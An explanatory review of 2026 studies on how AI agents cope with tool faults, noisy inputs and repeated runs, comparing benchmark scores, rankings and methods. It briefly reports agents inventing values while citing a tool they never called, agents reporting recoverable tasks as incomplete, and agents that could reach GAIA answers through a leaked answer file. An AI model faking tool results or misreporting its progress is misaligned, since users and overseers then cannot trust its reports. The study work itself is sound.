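ToolBench-X has 1,106 tasks on subjects such as shopping, health and personal finance, and most of them use four tools. Each task has one short answer, such as an amount or a date. Tian and colleagues had a language model write the tasks, the tools and the faults. A program then ran each task's intended solution with clean tools and its planned recovery with the fault in place, and both had to reach the same answer. Five reviewers also checked the tasks, and the final set excludes 144 of the 1,250 candidates.

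Each task has one of five types of fault. The last column averages the scores of the 12 models in the main test.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How to recover | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected form, such as with added units | Extract the value and convert it to the required form | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | Work out how the new behavior maps onto the old description | 42% |
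| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | Retry a limited number of times or use another tool | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Sources give incomplete or contradictory results | Check that every source is complete and resolve the contradictions | 32% |
| Invocation error | Software between the model and the tool drops or changes the arguments | Check the required inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |

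Output drift was the easiest fault for agents to handle here, although noisy tool output did the most damage in ToolRobustBench. The two results are compatible because output drift changes only the form of values, while ToolRobustBench also removed values and inserted wrong ones.

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. Most models did worse on tasks with more tools. GPT-4o, for example, solved 42% of tasks with up to three tools and 30% of those with five or more. Part of this decline may come from the limit of ten rounds per task, with one action per round. A task that needs five calls and a final answer leaves four rounds for recovery.

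### One task, two outcomes

In one published task, the agent must find the number of calories in a meal. The correct answer is 619 kcal, and the fault is an execution failure. The version below uses invented ingredients and tools to illustrate the benchmark's recovery rules.

Suppose the agent has separate tools for rice, chicken and salad dressing. The rice tool returns 205 and the dressing tool returns 134, but the chicken tool times out. A successful agent retries once and gets another timeout. It then looks up chicken in a general food database, which returns 280, and adds the three numbers to get 619.

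An unsuccessful agent also retries the chicken tool once. It then calls the rice and dressing tools again, although both had already worked, and gets no new information. As it runs out of rounds, it adds the two numbers it has and answers 339. It gets the same error message as the successful agent but doesn't look for the missing number elsewhere.

In the benchmark, models retried the same tool after their first failed call in 44% to 76% of runs, and fewer than 12% of runs ended immediately after that failure. Retrying is often the right response to a timeout, so these rates alone aren't evidence of poor judgment. The best model and GPT-4o both retried often, although GPT-4o solved only 36% of the tasks.

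Tian and colleagues also sorted the 8,130 failed runs by what the agent did. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, like the unsuccessful agent above. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. These shares depend on the sorting rules. The cut-offs for heavy tool use are medians, with about half the runs on each side, so a share close to half is not surprising.

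Unproductive calls account for 73% of GPT-4o's failures but only 28% of Doubao's. Doubao mostly fails by stopping early or giving an invalid answer (58%). A rule against repeating calls that have already worked might help GPT-4o, but it would do little for an agent that stops early.

### Clean tools, hints and extra rounds

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks under four conditions:

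- Faulty tools: the agent gets one attempt with the fault in place.
- Clean tools: the agent does the same task without the fault.
- Hint: if the attempt with faulty tools fails, the agent gets a short explanation of the fault and tries again.
- Extra rounds: if that attempt fails, the agent gets ten more rounds and a record of what it did, but no explanation.

The models scored 35 to 50 points higher with clean tools than with faulty ones (the difference between P0 and Ph from the first section). Hints restored 25.5 to 35.5 points, while extra rounds restored only 3.5 to 11.5. The published ranges imply that GPT-5.4 mini solved 97 of the 200 tasks on its first attempt, 104 with extra rounds, and 168 with hints. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is diagnosis rather than recovery.

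Three features of the experiment affect how much these numbers support that conclusion, starting with the choice of tasks. Tian and colleagues added faults only to tools that had already worked without them. This excludes broken tasks, but it also raises the clean score and so leaves more points to lose. The gap of 35 to 50 points therefore applies when the tools are known to work and every task has an added fault. It would probably be smaller on a less carefully checked set of tasks, and smaller still in real use, where many tasks involve no fault.

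Agents received hints or extra rounds only after a failure, so a second attempt could turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. This can inflate the gains from help, but it doesn't affect the gap between clean and faulty scores, which each come from a single attempt. Some of the gain from extra rounds may be luck, since a model that repeats a task sometimes succeeds the second time. The hint's advantage over extra rounds, 24 to 32 points, is a fairer measure of what the explanation added. The claim that hints recover 60 to 80 percent of the lost accuracy is too generous, because it compares two attempts with faulty tools to one with clean tools. In ordinary use, there is also no answer key to show when an agent needs a hint.

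The hints may also have contained part of the repair as well as a diagnosis. The tool-call instructions required the model to reuse values exactly "unless a hint explicitly requires normalization", and listed fields that a hint could require. The instructions also limited agents without hints to one retry per failed tool, but this limit did not apply to agents with hints. The experiment shows that the models could solve most of the failed tasks with specific help, but not how much of that help was diagnosis.

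### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. He gave six models 24 multi-step BFCL tasks and introduced one fault per run. The tools worked normally afterward, unless the fault had removed a tool. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error but only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so after 26.8% of successful calls in runs without a fault, so some of the apparent detections may be false alarms.

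These results support the view that agents often miss hidden faults. But agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison mixes different types of fault. Among runs with the same type, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often, but the link became weaker, and could be due to chance, once Kraishan also accounted for which model was used.

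The measure of recovery is rough, so this study can't rule out a larger benefit from noticing. A run counted as recovered if it left the system in the same state as a clean run by the same model, but even two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. An agent that passed a wrong value on to the user could also count as recovered, as long as it changed nothing in the system.

More reasoning did not solve the problem in this experiment. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length with versions from the same families that don't. The reasoning models noticed fewer faults (by 9 points) and changed their next action more often (by 10 points), but the two groups recovered about equally often. Asking two Claude models to check every tool result made no clear difference to how often they noticed faults.

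A more detailed warning can help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with tool faults. The faults were either visible (an error message) or hidden (a plausible but wrong result), and either temporary or permanent. In one condition, they warned the models before the task that tools might fail and described ways to recover. The table shows the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 77% of the tasks when there were no faults.

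| Fault | No warning | With warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49% | 76% |
| Visible, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Hidden, temporary | 6% | 28% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6% | 25% |

The warning removed almost all of the loss from visible, temporary faults. It helped less with hidden faults, probably because the agent still had to work out which result was wrong. This fits the idea that diagnosis is a bottleneck.

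The low score for visible, permanent faults is harder to explain by poor diagnosis alone. The agent sees that the call failed, but it still has to find another route or recognize that none exists. It also has to work out that the fault is permanent, which is part of diagnosis, so the table doesn't completely separate diagnosis from the search for another route.

Recovery advice can even lower an agent's success rate. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks in GitLab, which software teams use to manage files and problem reports. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with recovery advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 points compared with the reminder. The differences for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 were 0 and +1.1 points, but both are uncertain because some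 results are missing.

In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral reminder and failed with the advice. All 20 involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agents could have tried again, but they reported that the task was incomplete. They may have stopped because the advice ended by telling them to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked, although another part of the message could also be responsible.

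Gupta later revised the advice and added information about which calls had run. On a new set of related tasks, GPT-4o mini's completion rate was then about 10 points higher than with neutral feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, tested on an earlier set, already completed every recoverable case with a known result under neutral feedback, so they had no room to improve. The tasks were easier than those in ToolBench-X in some ways, because the instructions supplied the exact text to enter and the agent software handled some recovery automatically. Still, the results suggest that newer models with good software can cope with many visible faults.

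Better software can also improve recovery, even when the model is no better at diagnosing faults. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when no faults were present. When faults were added to the tasks they had completed, they recovered in only 46.7%. The recovery rate was 42.8% with simple retries and 53.5% with idempotency, a safeguard that keeps a repeated call from taking effect twice, for example by charging a customer again.

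Agents often fail because they don't work out what went wrong, especially when the fault is hidden, but this is not the only cause. Some agents know that a call has failed and still choose a poor next step, and others could recover if the software made retrying safe.

### Skipped, ignored and invented results

An agent can also misuse a tool that works correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 single questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a value different from the one the model is likely to remember. For example, if a model remembers a share price of about $180 and the tool returns $247.83, the answer shows which value it used. The other 250 are general questions that the model should answer without a tool.

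A fixed set of rules and two language models labelled each answer, and the majority label was final. The last column of the table covers the 250 general questions, and the others cover the 750 that needed a tool.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented data | Called a tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
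| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 75.0% | 19.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 9.5% |

The most common failure was not calling the tool, which happened about four times as often as ignoring its result. Inventing data was rare, but Soni used that label only when the model had called the tool. In some answers, glm-4-9b, which Soni left out of the main ranking, named a tool as its source and gave plausible values without having called it. Soni counted these as skipped calls, but a user would see an invented result.

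Whether a model calls tools unnecessarily doesn't depend only on its size. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size, but Llama answered 9% of the general questions correctly without a tool, compared with 98% for Qwen. A test in which every question needs a tool would not show this difference.

The low rate of ignored results is less reassuring than it looks, because Soni's instructions for the finance questions told models to treat a tool's value as the truth, even if it surprised them. That rule suited the test, where the tool's value was always the correct answer. The tasks with hidden faults in *When Tools Fail* instead require agents to question tool results. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a shop's system that reports a negative number of items in stock, which an agent should question before using. A model that always accepts tool results would do well on Soni's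 questions but would pass the impossible number on to the user.

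## Does a high clean score predict a high score under noise?

People choosing a model for an agent often have only clean scores to compare. Even if those scores overstate success, they may still rank the models correctly. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest set of results for checking this. It tested about two dozen models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, VitaBench's delivery and in-store service tasks, and search questions. Clean scores predicted the overall ranking under noise well, but they predicted the order of the best models much less well.

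### Noise tuned to do damage

User-side noise changes what the customer writes. In one published example, a traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. In the noisy versions, the traveller asks vaguely, gives contradictory information (thinking the limit is one or three), repeats things, digresses about in-flight meals, or asks whether an extra suitcase might be accepted anyway.

Tool-side noise changes what the tool returns. The tool may fail, leave out fields, return wrong facts, add a misleading hint or include irrelevant data that makes the answer hard to find. In the example, the correct record allows one bag. A wrong version allows three, and a misleading one adds a note that passengers can often bring extra bags for free.

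Wang and colleagues took these categories from records of real use, but they did not copy the noise itself from those records. A language model writes it, following a prompt that they revised repeatedly to hurt a reference agent, o3, as much as possible:

θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that G(x; θ) is still solvable.

Here x is the original task, θ is the prompt, G is the model that writes the noise, A is the reference agent, and L is the loss in A's performance. The researchers then used the same fixed prompt for every model. This could have put o3 at a disadvantage, but tool noise reduced o3's performance on τ²-bench less than any other model's.

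The requirement that tasks stay solvable matters most for wrong facts. An agent that receives the record with three bags needs some way to discover that the correct number is one, and the published example doesn't show how it could.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter score, which counts a run only if the outcome is correct and every step was valid. A language model marks each step 1 or 0, and the score is the product of these marks and the mark for the outcome. An agent that ignored a failed lookup and guessed the right number of suitcases would get 0. This removes lucky successes, but a good run also gets 0 if the language model wrongly marks one step 0.

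### The clean leader lost first place

The table gives success rates on τ²-bench, averaged over four runs per task. The last two columns refer to tool noise.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% | 31 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 72% | 61% | 20 | 75% |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | 75% | 68% | 56% | 19 | 75% |
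| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 62% | 48% | 26 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% | 16 | 78% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 13 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 46% | 37% | 16 | 70% |
| Average of all 25 results | 64% | 56% | 42% | 22 | 65% |

Qwen3-Max with thinking had the best clean score and stayed first under user noise. Under tool noise it fell behind GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, although o3's clean score was 17 points lower.

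For a buyer, choosing the wrong model would have mattered much less than expecting the wrong success rate. Someone who picked Qwen3-Max for its clean score would have got a 56% success rate under this tool noise, 5 points below GPT-5.2's 61%. The clean score overstated Qwen3-Max's success under noise by 31 points.

### Why the order mostly survives

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The 25 published results for τ²-bench give these values:

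| Clean score compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Score under user noise | 0.96 |
| Score under tool noise | 0.89 |
| Retention under tool noise | 0.51 |
| Drop under tool noise | 0.20 |

The correlation between clean scores and scores under tool noise is also high on VitaBench (0.92) and the search questions (0.94). So clean scores predict noisy scores well, but they are of little help in predicting how many points a model will lose.

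These two results are compatible. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why rankings are easier to predict than scores when a test uses only some of a benchmark's tasks or different agent software, and the same reasoning works for noise. Suppose that

noisy score = α × clean score + β + ε,

where α is positive, β is a shift that affects every model equally, and ε is what is peculiar to one model. A large negative β lowers all the scores without changing their order. Only ε can change the order, and only if it is large compared with the differences between the models' clean scores.

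On τ²-bench, the best-fitting line predicts a score under tool noise of roughly 0.90 × clean score − 16 points. Models' scores under noise typically differ from this line by about 4 points, while their clean scores typically differ from the average by 10. Noise therefore lowers every model's score substantially, but a weak model rarely outscores a strong one because of it.

This argument fails when the clean scores are close together. Among the ten best clean results, both the clean scores and the drops typically vary by about 5 points, and the correlation between clean score and score under tool noise is only 0.41. With ten results that figure is uncertain, but buyers are most likely to be comparing these models. High clean scores can also weaken the correlation, because they leave less room for models to differ. Zheng and colleagues measured mostly high clean scores, though these still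 varied between models and tasks.

Luck may also explain some of the top model's drop in score. The highest scorer on any test is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so its score would tend to fall somewhat on a second test even without noise.

### Do models that reason more cope better?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that, in most scenarios, models that reason at length before acting ("thinking" models) were less robust than models that don't. They suggest that a thinking model may treat noise as meaningful and build a plausible argument around it.

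Their main results don't show that disadvantage on the interactive tasks. The table gives the average share of the clean score that each group kept.

| Test | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 69% | 62% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 90% | 87% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 79% | 74% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 83% | 79% |
| Search, tool noise | 78% | 82% |

The two groups contain different models, so comparing the same model with and without thinking is fairer. Eight models were tested both ways, and on τ²-bench under tool noise, six of them kept a larger share of their clean score with thinking. The gains were about 10 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much smaller for the other four.

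The answer also depends on whether the measure is the drop in score or the score under noise. Five of the eight lost more points with thinking, partly because thinking had raised their clean scores and they had more to lose. For Qwen3-Max, thinking increased the drop from 23 to 31 points but raised the score under tool noise from 34% to 56%, so a user would still want the thinking version.

The weaker claim, that ability and robustness are not strongly correlated, holds up better. The correlation of clean score is 0.20 with the drop and 0.51 with retention, so better models keep a somewhat larger share of their success, with many exceptions. (A clean τ²-bench score is only a rough measure of reasoning ability.)

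### How far the numbers can be trusted

The score drops in *AgentNoiseBench* don't estimate how much ordinary faults would lower scores, because researchers optimised the noise against a strong agent. Such noise lies between an accident and an attack, and it will often be worse than a random timeout or a customer's careless wording. The drops also don't measure how often real agents meet such faults. The ranking of models could change under ordinary faults too, since a model that copes well with misleading notes may cope badly with a slow service.

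The number of tasks is also small, because Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of the interactive ones. Every clean score for the airline part of τ²-bench is a multiple of 1/48, which is consistent with 12 tasks run four times each. If so, each task accounts for about 8 points of the airline score.

Under tool noise, the models in second to fifth place on τ²-bench score within one point of each other, but repeated runs of some of them vary by 3 or 4 points, so their order is not meaningful. GPT-5.2's 5-point lead over Qwen3-Max is hard to explain by run-to-run variation, but a different sample of tasks might still reverse it.

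The detailed results contain some apparent mistakes. On one set of search questions, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-3.5-turbo have identical scores in every column. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 models has the same score with rule-probing requests as with clean ones. The correlations above don't use these detailed results, but possible errors like these are another reason not to read much into small differences.

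### Results for newer models

Three other studies from 2026 allow a similar comparison. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) compares eight models on τ²-bench and VitaBench with and without randomly added noise. It comes from Meituan, a Chinese company whose researchers also worked on AgentNoiseBench.

In *AgentPerturb*, a study from October, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the newest, on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and legal work) and 25 from Toolathlon (long tasks in ordinary software). They made 12 noisy versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools.

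| Test | Rank correlation, clean and noisy | Clean leader | Leader's score, clean → noisy | Best noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (Meituan) | 0.35 | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 → 57.3 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench (Meituan) | 0.98 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.5 → 20.8 | 20.8 |
| APEX-Agents | 0.65 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 80.6 |
| Toolathlon | 0.98 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.0 → 29.7 | 29.7 |

Both low correlations are weaker evidence against clean rankings than they appear. Meituan took all or part of every rival's clean τ²-bench results from outside reports, and ran its own tests with a different simulated customer and corrected airline tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's 33-point fall may therefore reflect both noise and a change of test. On VitaBench, where Meituan ran both the clean and the noisy tests itself, the models' ranking hardly changed.

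The low correlation for APEX-Agents depends mostly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from first place to seventh. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.88. Its fall is puzzling because a 41-point drop over 300 noisy runs should mean many runs failed where the clean run succeeded, but Xu and colleagues found only 10. Partial credit on these tasks may explain some of the difference. The clean score is also uncertain because it comes from a single run of each of 25 tasks.

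Even so, models with the same clean score can score very differently under noise. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan-3-High both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but with noise they scored 36.4 and 54.1, respectively. Xu and colleagues also compared robustness with a general index of model capability. In percentage terms, the scores of the three most capable models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3) fell less than half as much as those of the others, but the trend across all the models was weak and could be due to chance.

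*When Tools Fail* provides a more convincing case of a leader losing its place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best clean score, 77.0%, but averaged only 21.9% across the four kinds of fault, while GPT-5.5 fell from 70.0% to 31.2%. The order under noise also depended on the instructions. When Zhu and colleagues warned the models that tools might fail, Claude rose to 42.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 46.3%. They also found that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than success on fault-free tasks, which suggests that clean scores may overstate performance under noise more as models grow.

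### Different tasks changed the order more than noise did

All these correlations compare clean and noisy versions of the same tasks. A buyer's own tasks will differ from the benchmark's, and that difference seems to affect the ranking more than noise does. In Wang and colleagues' results, clean τ²-bench scores correlate at 0.66 with clean VitaBench scores and at 0.65 with VitaBench scores under tool noise. Once the tasks had changed, adding noise made the clean ranking hardly any less useful.

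Published comparisons of other agent benchmarks vary even more. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between pairs of benchmarks from a set of six. It also reports correlations between public and hidden tests of 0.69 for one set of 20 entries and −0.13 for another set of 13, though the true value of the latter could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

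## Does success on one run predict success on the next?

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks on every run. This matters to a company whose customers make the same request and expect the same result.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. Over k runs, the two standard measures are

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

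pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k.

The chance that at least one of several runs succeeds suits work where someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as code that comes with automatic tests. The chance that every run succeeds matters more when nobody checks the results. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this second kind of measure for AI systems in general.

Three invented agents with the same average show how much the two measures can differ.

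| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, and never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 (the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed) of 0.9^8, or 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the rest has the same average score, but its pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 0.58. Raising the average score to the power k gives the lowest possible pass^k, which occurs when every task has the same chance of success. The true figure may be much higher, and measuring it requires repeated runs of each task.

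Researchers have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If four out of five runs succeed, squaring the observed 80% gives a pass^2 of 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 slightly on average. Counting pairs of runs avoids this bias. Six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, which gives an estimate of 60%.

The intraclass correlation shows how much one run reveals about the next. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured it with 64 runs per question. It was about 0.70 on FRAMES, a set of retrieval and reasoning questions, but only 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA. For results that are either right or wrong, the chance of a second success after a first is

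average + correlation × (1 − average).

So an agent with an average success rate of 40% would have an 82% chance of repeating a success if the correlation were 0.70, but only a 58% chance if it were 0.30.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors.

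Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five rephrasings of each request, with injected tool faults, and with changed data formats and parameter names. Where a model supported it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

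Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails a task is as consistent on it as one that always succeeds.

Robustness is retention, capped at 1, so a gain under noise counts the same as no change. The table lists all 12 metrics, with the lowest and highest scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks.

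| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether successful runs use the same types of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether successful runs follow the same sequence | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
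| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Formats | Share of accuracy kept when formats and parameter names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Rephrasing | Share of accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent solves (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
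| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | One minus the average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

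### How often did agents repeat a success?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model development brought large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The two trends are hard to compare directly because the scales differ. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of that score, and even the three least accurate agents score above 0.9 on robustness, so that part of the score had little room to rise.

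Consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that an agent repeats a success. An agent's accuracy and outcome consistency are enough to estimate this, with a correction for having only five runs. If C is outcome consistency, the estimate is

1 − (5/4) × (1 − C) / (4 × accuracy).

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | 79.0% | 0.87 | 95% |
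| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 94% |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% |

After succeeding at a task once, the best agents fail about one repeat in twenty. The least accurate agent has a high consistency score mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

These figures replace lower ones from an early draft of the study. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that draft, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The formula used then, described in Princeton's *Methodology*, gave a task zero if even one run differed from the others, so the old figures were the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers also blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including through a file that contained them and through copies on the web.

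Successful runs used similar types of actions, but the order of those actions varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

Inconsistency would matter less if agents' stated confidence identified the runs likely to fail, because a person could then check those runs. Newer models' stated confidence is more accurate on average. But on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest stated confidence improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. On GAIA, newer models' stated confidence was generally no better than older models' at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

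### Rephrased requests still separated the models

For most agents, rephrasing lowered accuracy more than tool faults or changed formats did. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For example, one rephrased question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower begins "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is".

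Most of the leading models handled such requests well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

Some of the loss may come from the rephrasings themselves. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information, but the published procedure then removed only stray formatting and very short outputs, so a rephrasing that lost a detail would count against the agent. In the BFCL study described earlier, strict matching of values explained most of the apparent harm from rephrasing, so having people check the rephrasings would make this result more convincing.

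By contrast, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under tool faults, and nine did so when the formats changed. The format changes left the information intact. For example, flight_number became flightNumber, 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole response sat inside an extra layer of data.

### Why did tool faults do so little damage?

The high fault scores seem to contradict ToolBench-X, where agents scored 35 to 50 points lower with faulty tools than with clean ones on the same tasks. The two tests use different tasks, and their faults differ in how often they reach the agent, how visible they are, and whether a retry fixes them.

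Frequency probably explains most of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but far fewer faults reached the agent if the software followed their published pseudocode. There, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that still fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

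or about 2%. (The accompanying text describes these retries as the agent's own.) In a task with ten calls, the agent would then have about a 19% chance of seeing any fault at all, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it.

Tian and colleagues, by contrast, put a fault into every ToolBench-X task. If only 19% of those tasks had contained a fault, the loss would have been about 7 to 10 points instead of 35 to 50.

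By the same arithmetic, the Princeton fault scores are weak evidence of recovery. On tasks with ten calls, an agent that gave up at the first visible fault would still keep about 81% of its clean score, which equals the lowest fault score in the study, and it would keep more on tasks with fewer calls. The three least accurate agents, which solved 17% to 28% of tasks, all had a perfect fault score of 1.00. It is more likely that they rarely met a serious fault than that all three were very good at recovering.

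Retries also helped more in the Princeton test, where a repeat of a failed call had about a 98% chance of working. In ToolBench-X, some faults require another tool or a different way of reading the data. Agents without hints were also told to retry a failed tool at most once, and had only ten rounds per task.

Kraishan's experiment supports this explanation. When a tool disappeared, his agents reached the same final state as a clean run in only 39.9% of runs, compared with 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. Timeouts and other faults that affected a single call made no clear difference. But in *When Tools Fail*, visible, temporary faults that a retry could fix lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 77% to 49%. So being easy to repair is not enough to explain why some faults leave scores near the ceiling.

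The Princeton faults were also easy to see. Explicit errors such as timeouts and refused connections made up 90% of them, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None was a complete, plausible record with a wrong value. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already studied how models tend to trust tools that give wrong results without an error message, such as a broken calculator.

The best-controlled evidence on the visibility of errors comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*. They gave ten models the same recorded history of an online-shopping task up to a chosen point, where it contained the correct value, a plausible wrong value (a silent error) or an open error. The agent then continued freely with working tools. In one silent error, a tool that describes users' interests labels a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video he watched mentioned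 it.

Across 167 such cases, silent errors cut success roughly in half, and every model did worse on them than on open errors. Adding a checker made agents detect problems and fetch the data again more often, but improved final success only a little.

Silent faults are therefore harder, all else being equal, but they can't be the main reason for the gap between the Princeton study and ToolBench-X. The ToolBench-X models solved only 33% of the tasks that contained timeouts and crashes, even though those faults are visible.

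ToolBench-X uses only tasks whose tools had already worked, which raises the clean score, but this selection does not fully explain the gap between scores with and without faults. The gap remains when it is measured as the share of the clean score a model keeps, rather than the points it loses. GPT-5.4 mini solved 97 of 200 tasks (48.5%) with faults and at least 35 percentage points more without them, so it kept at most 58% of its clean score. The choice of faults may matter more than the choice of tasks, since the instructions for creating the faults asked for "an observable and meaningful failure".

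The two results are therefore compatible. Faults that reach an agent can do serious damage, but in the Princeton test they rarely reached the agent. Nobody has run the same models on both sets of faults, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Repeating the Princeton test without the automatic retries would be a simple check.

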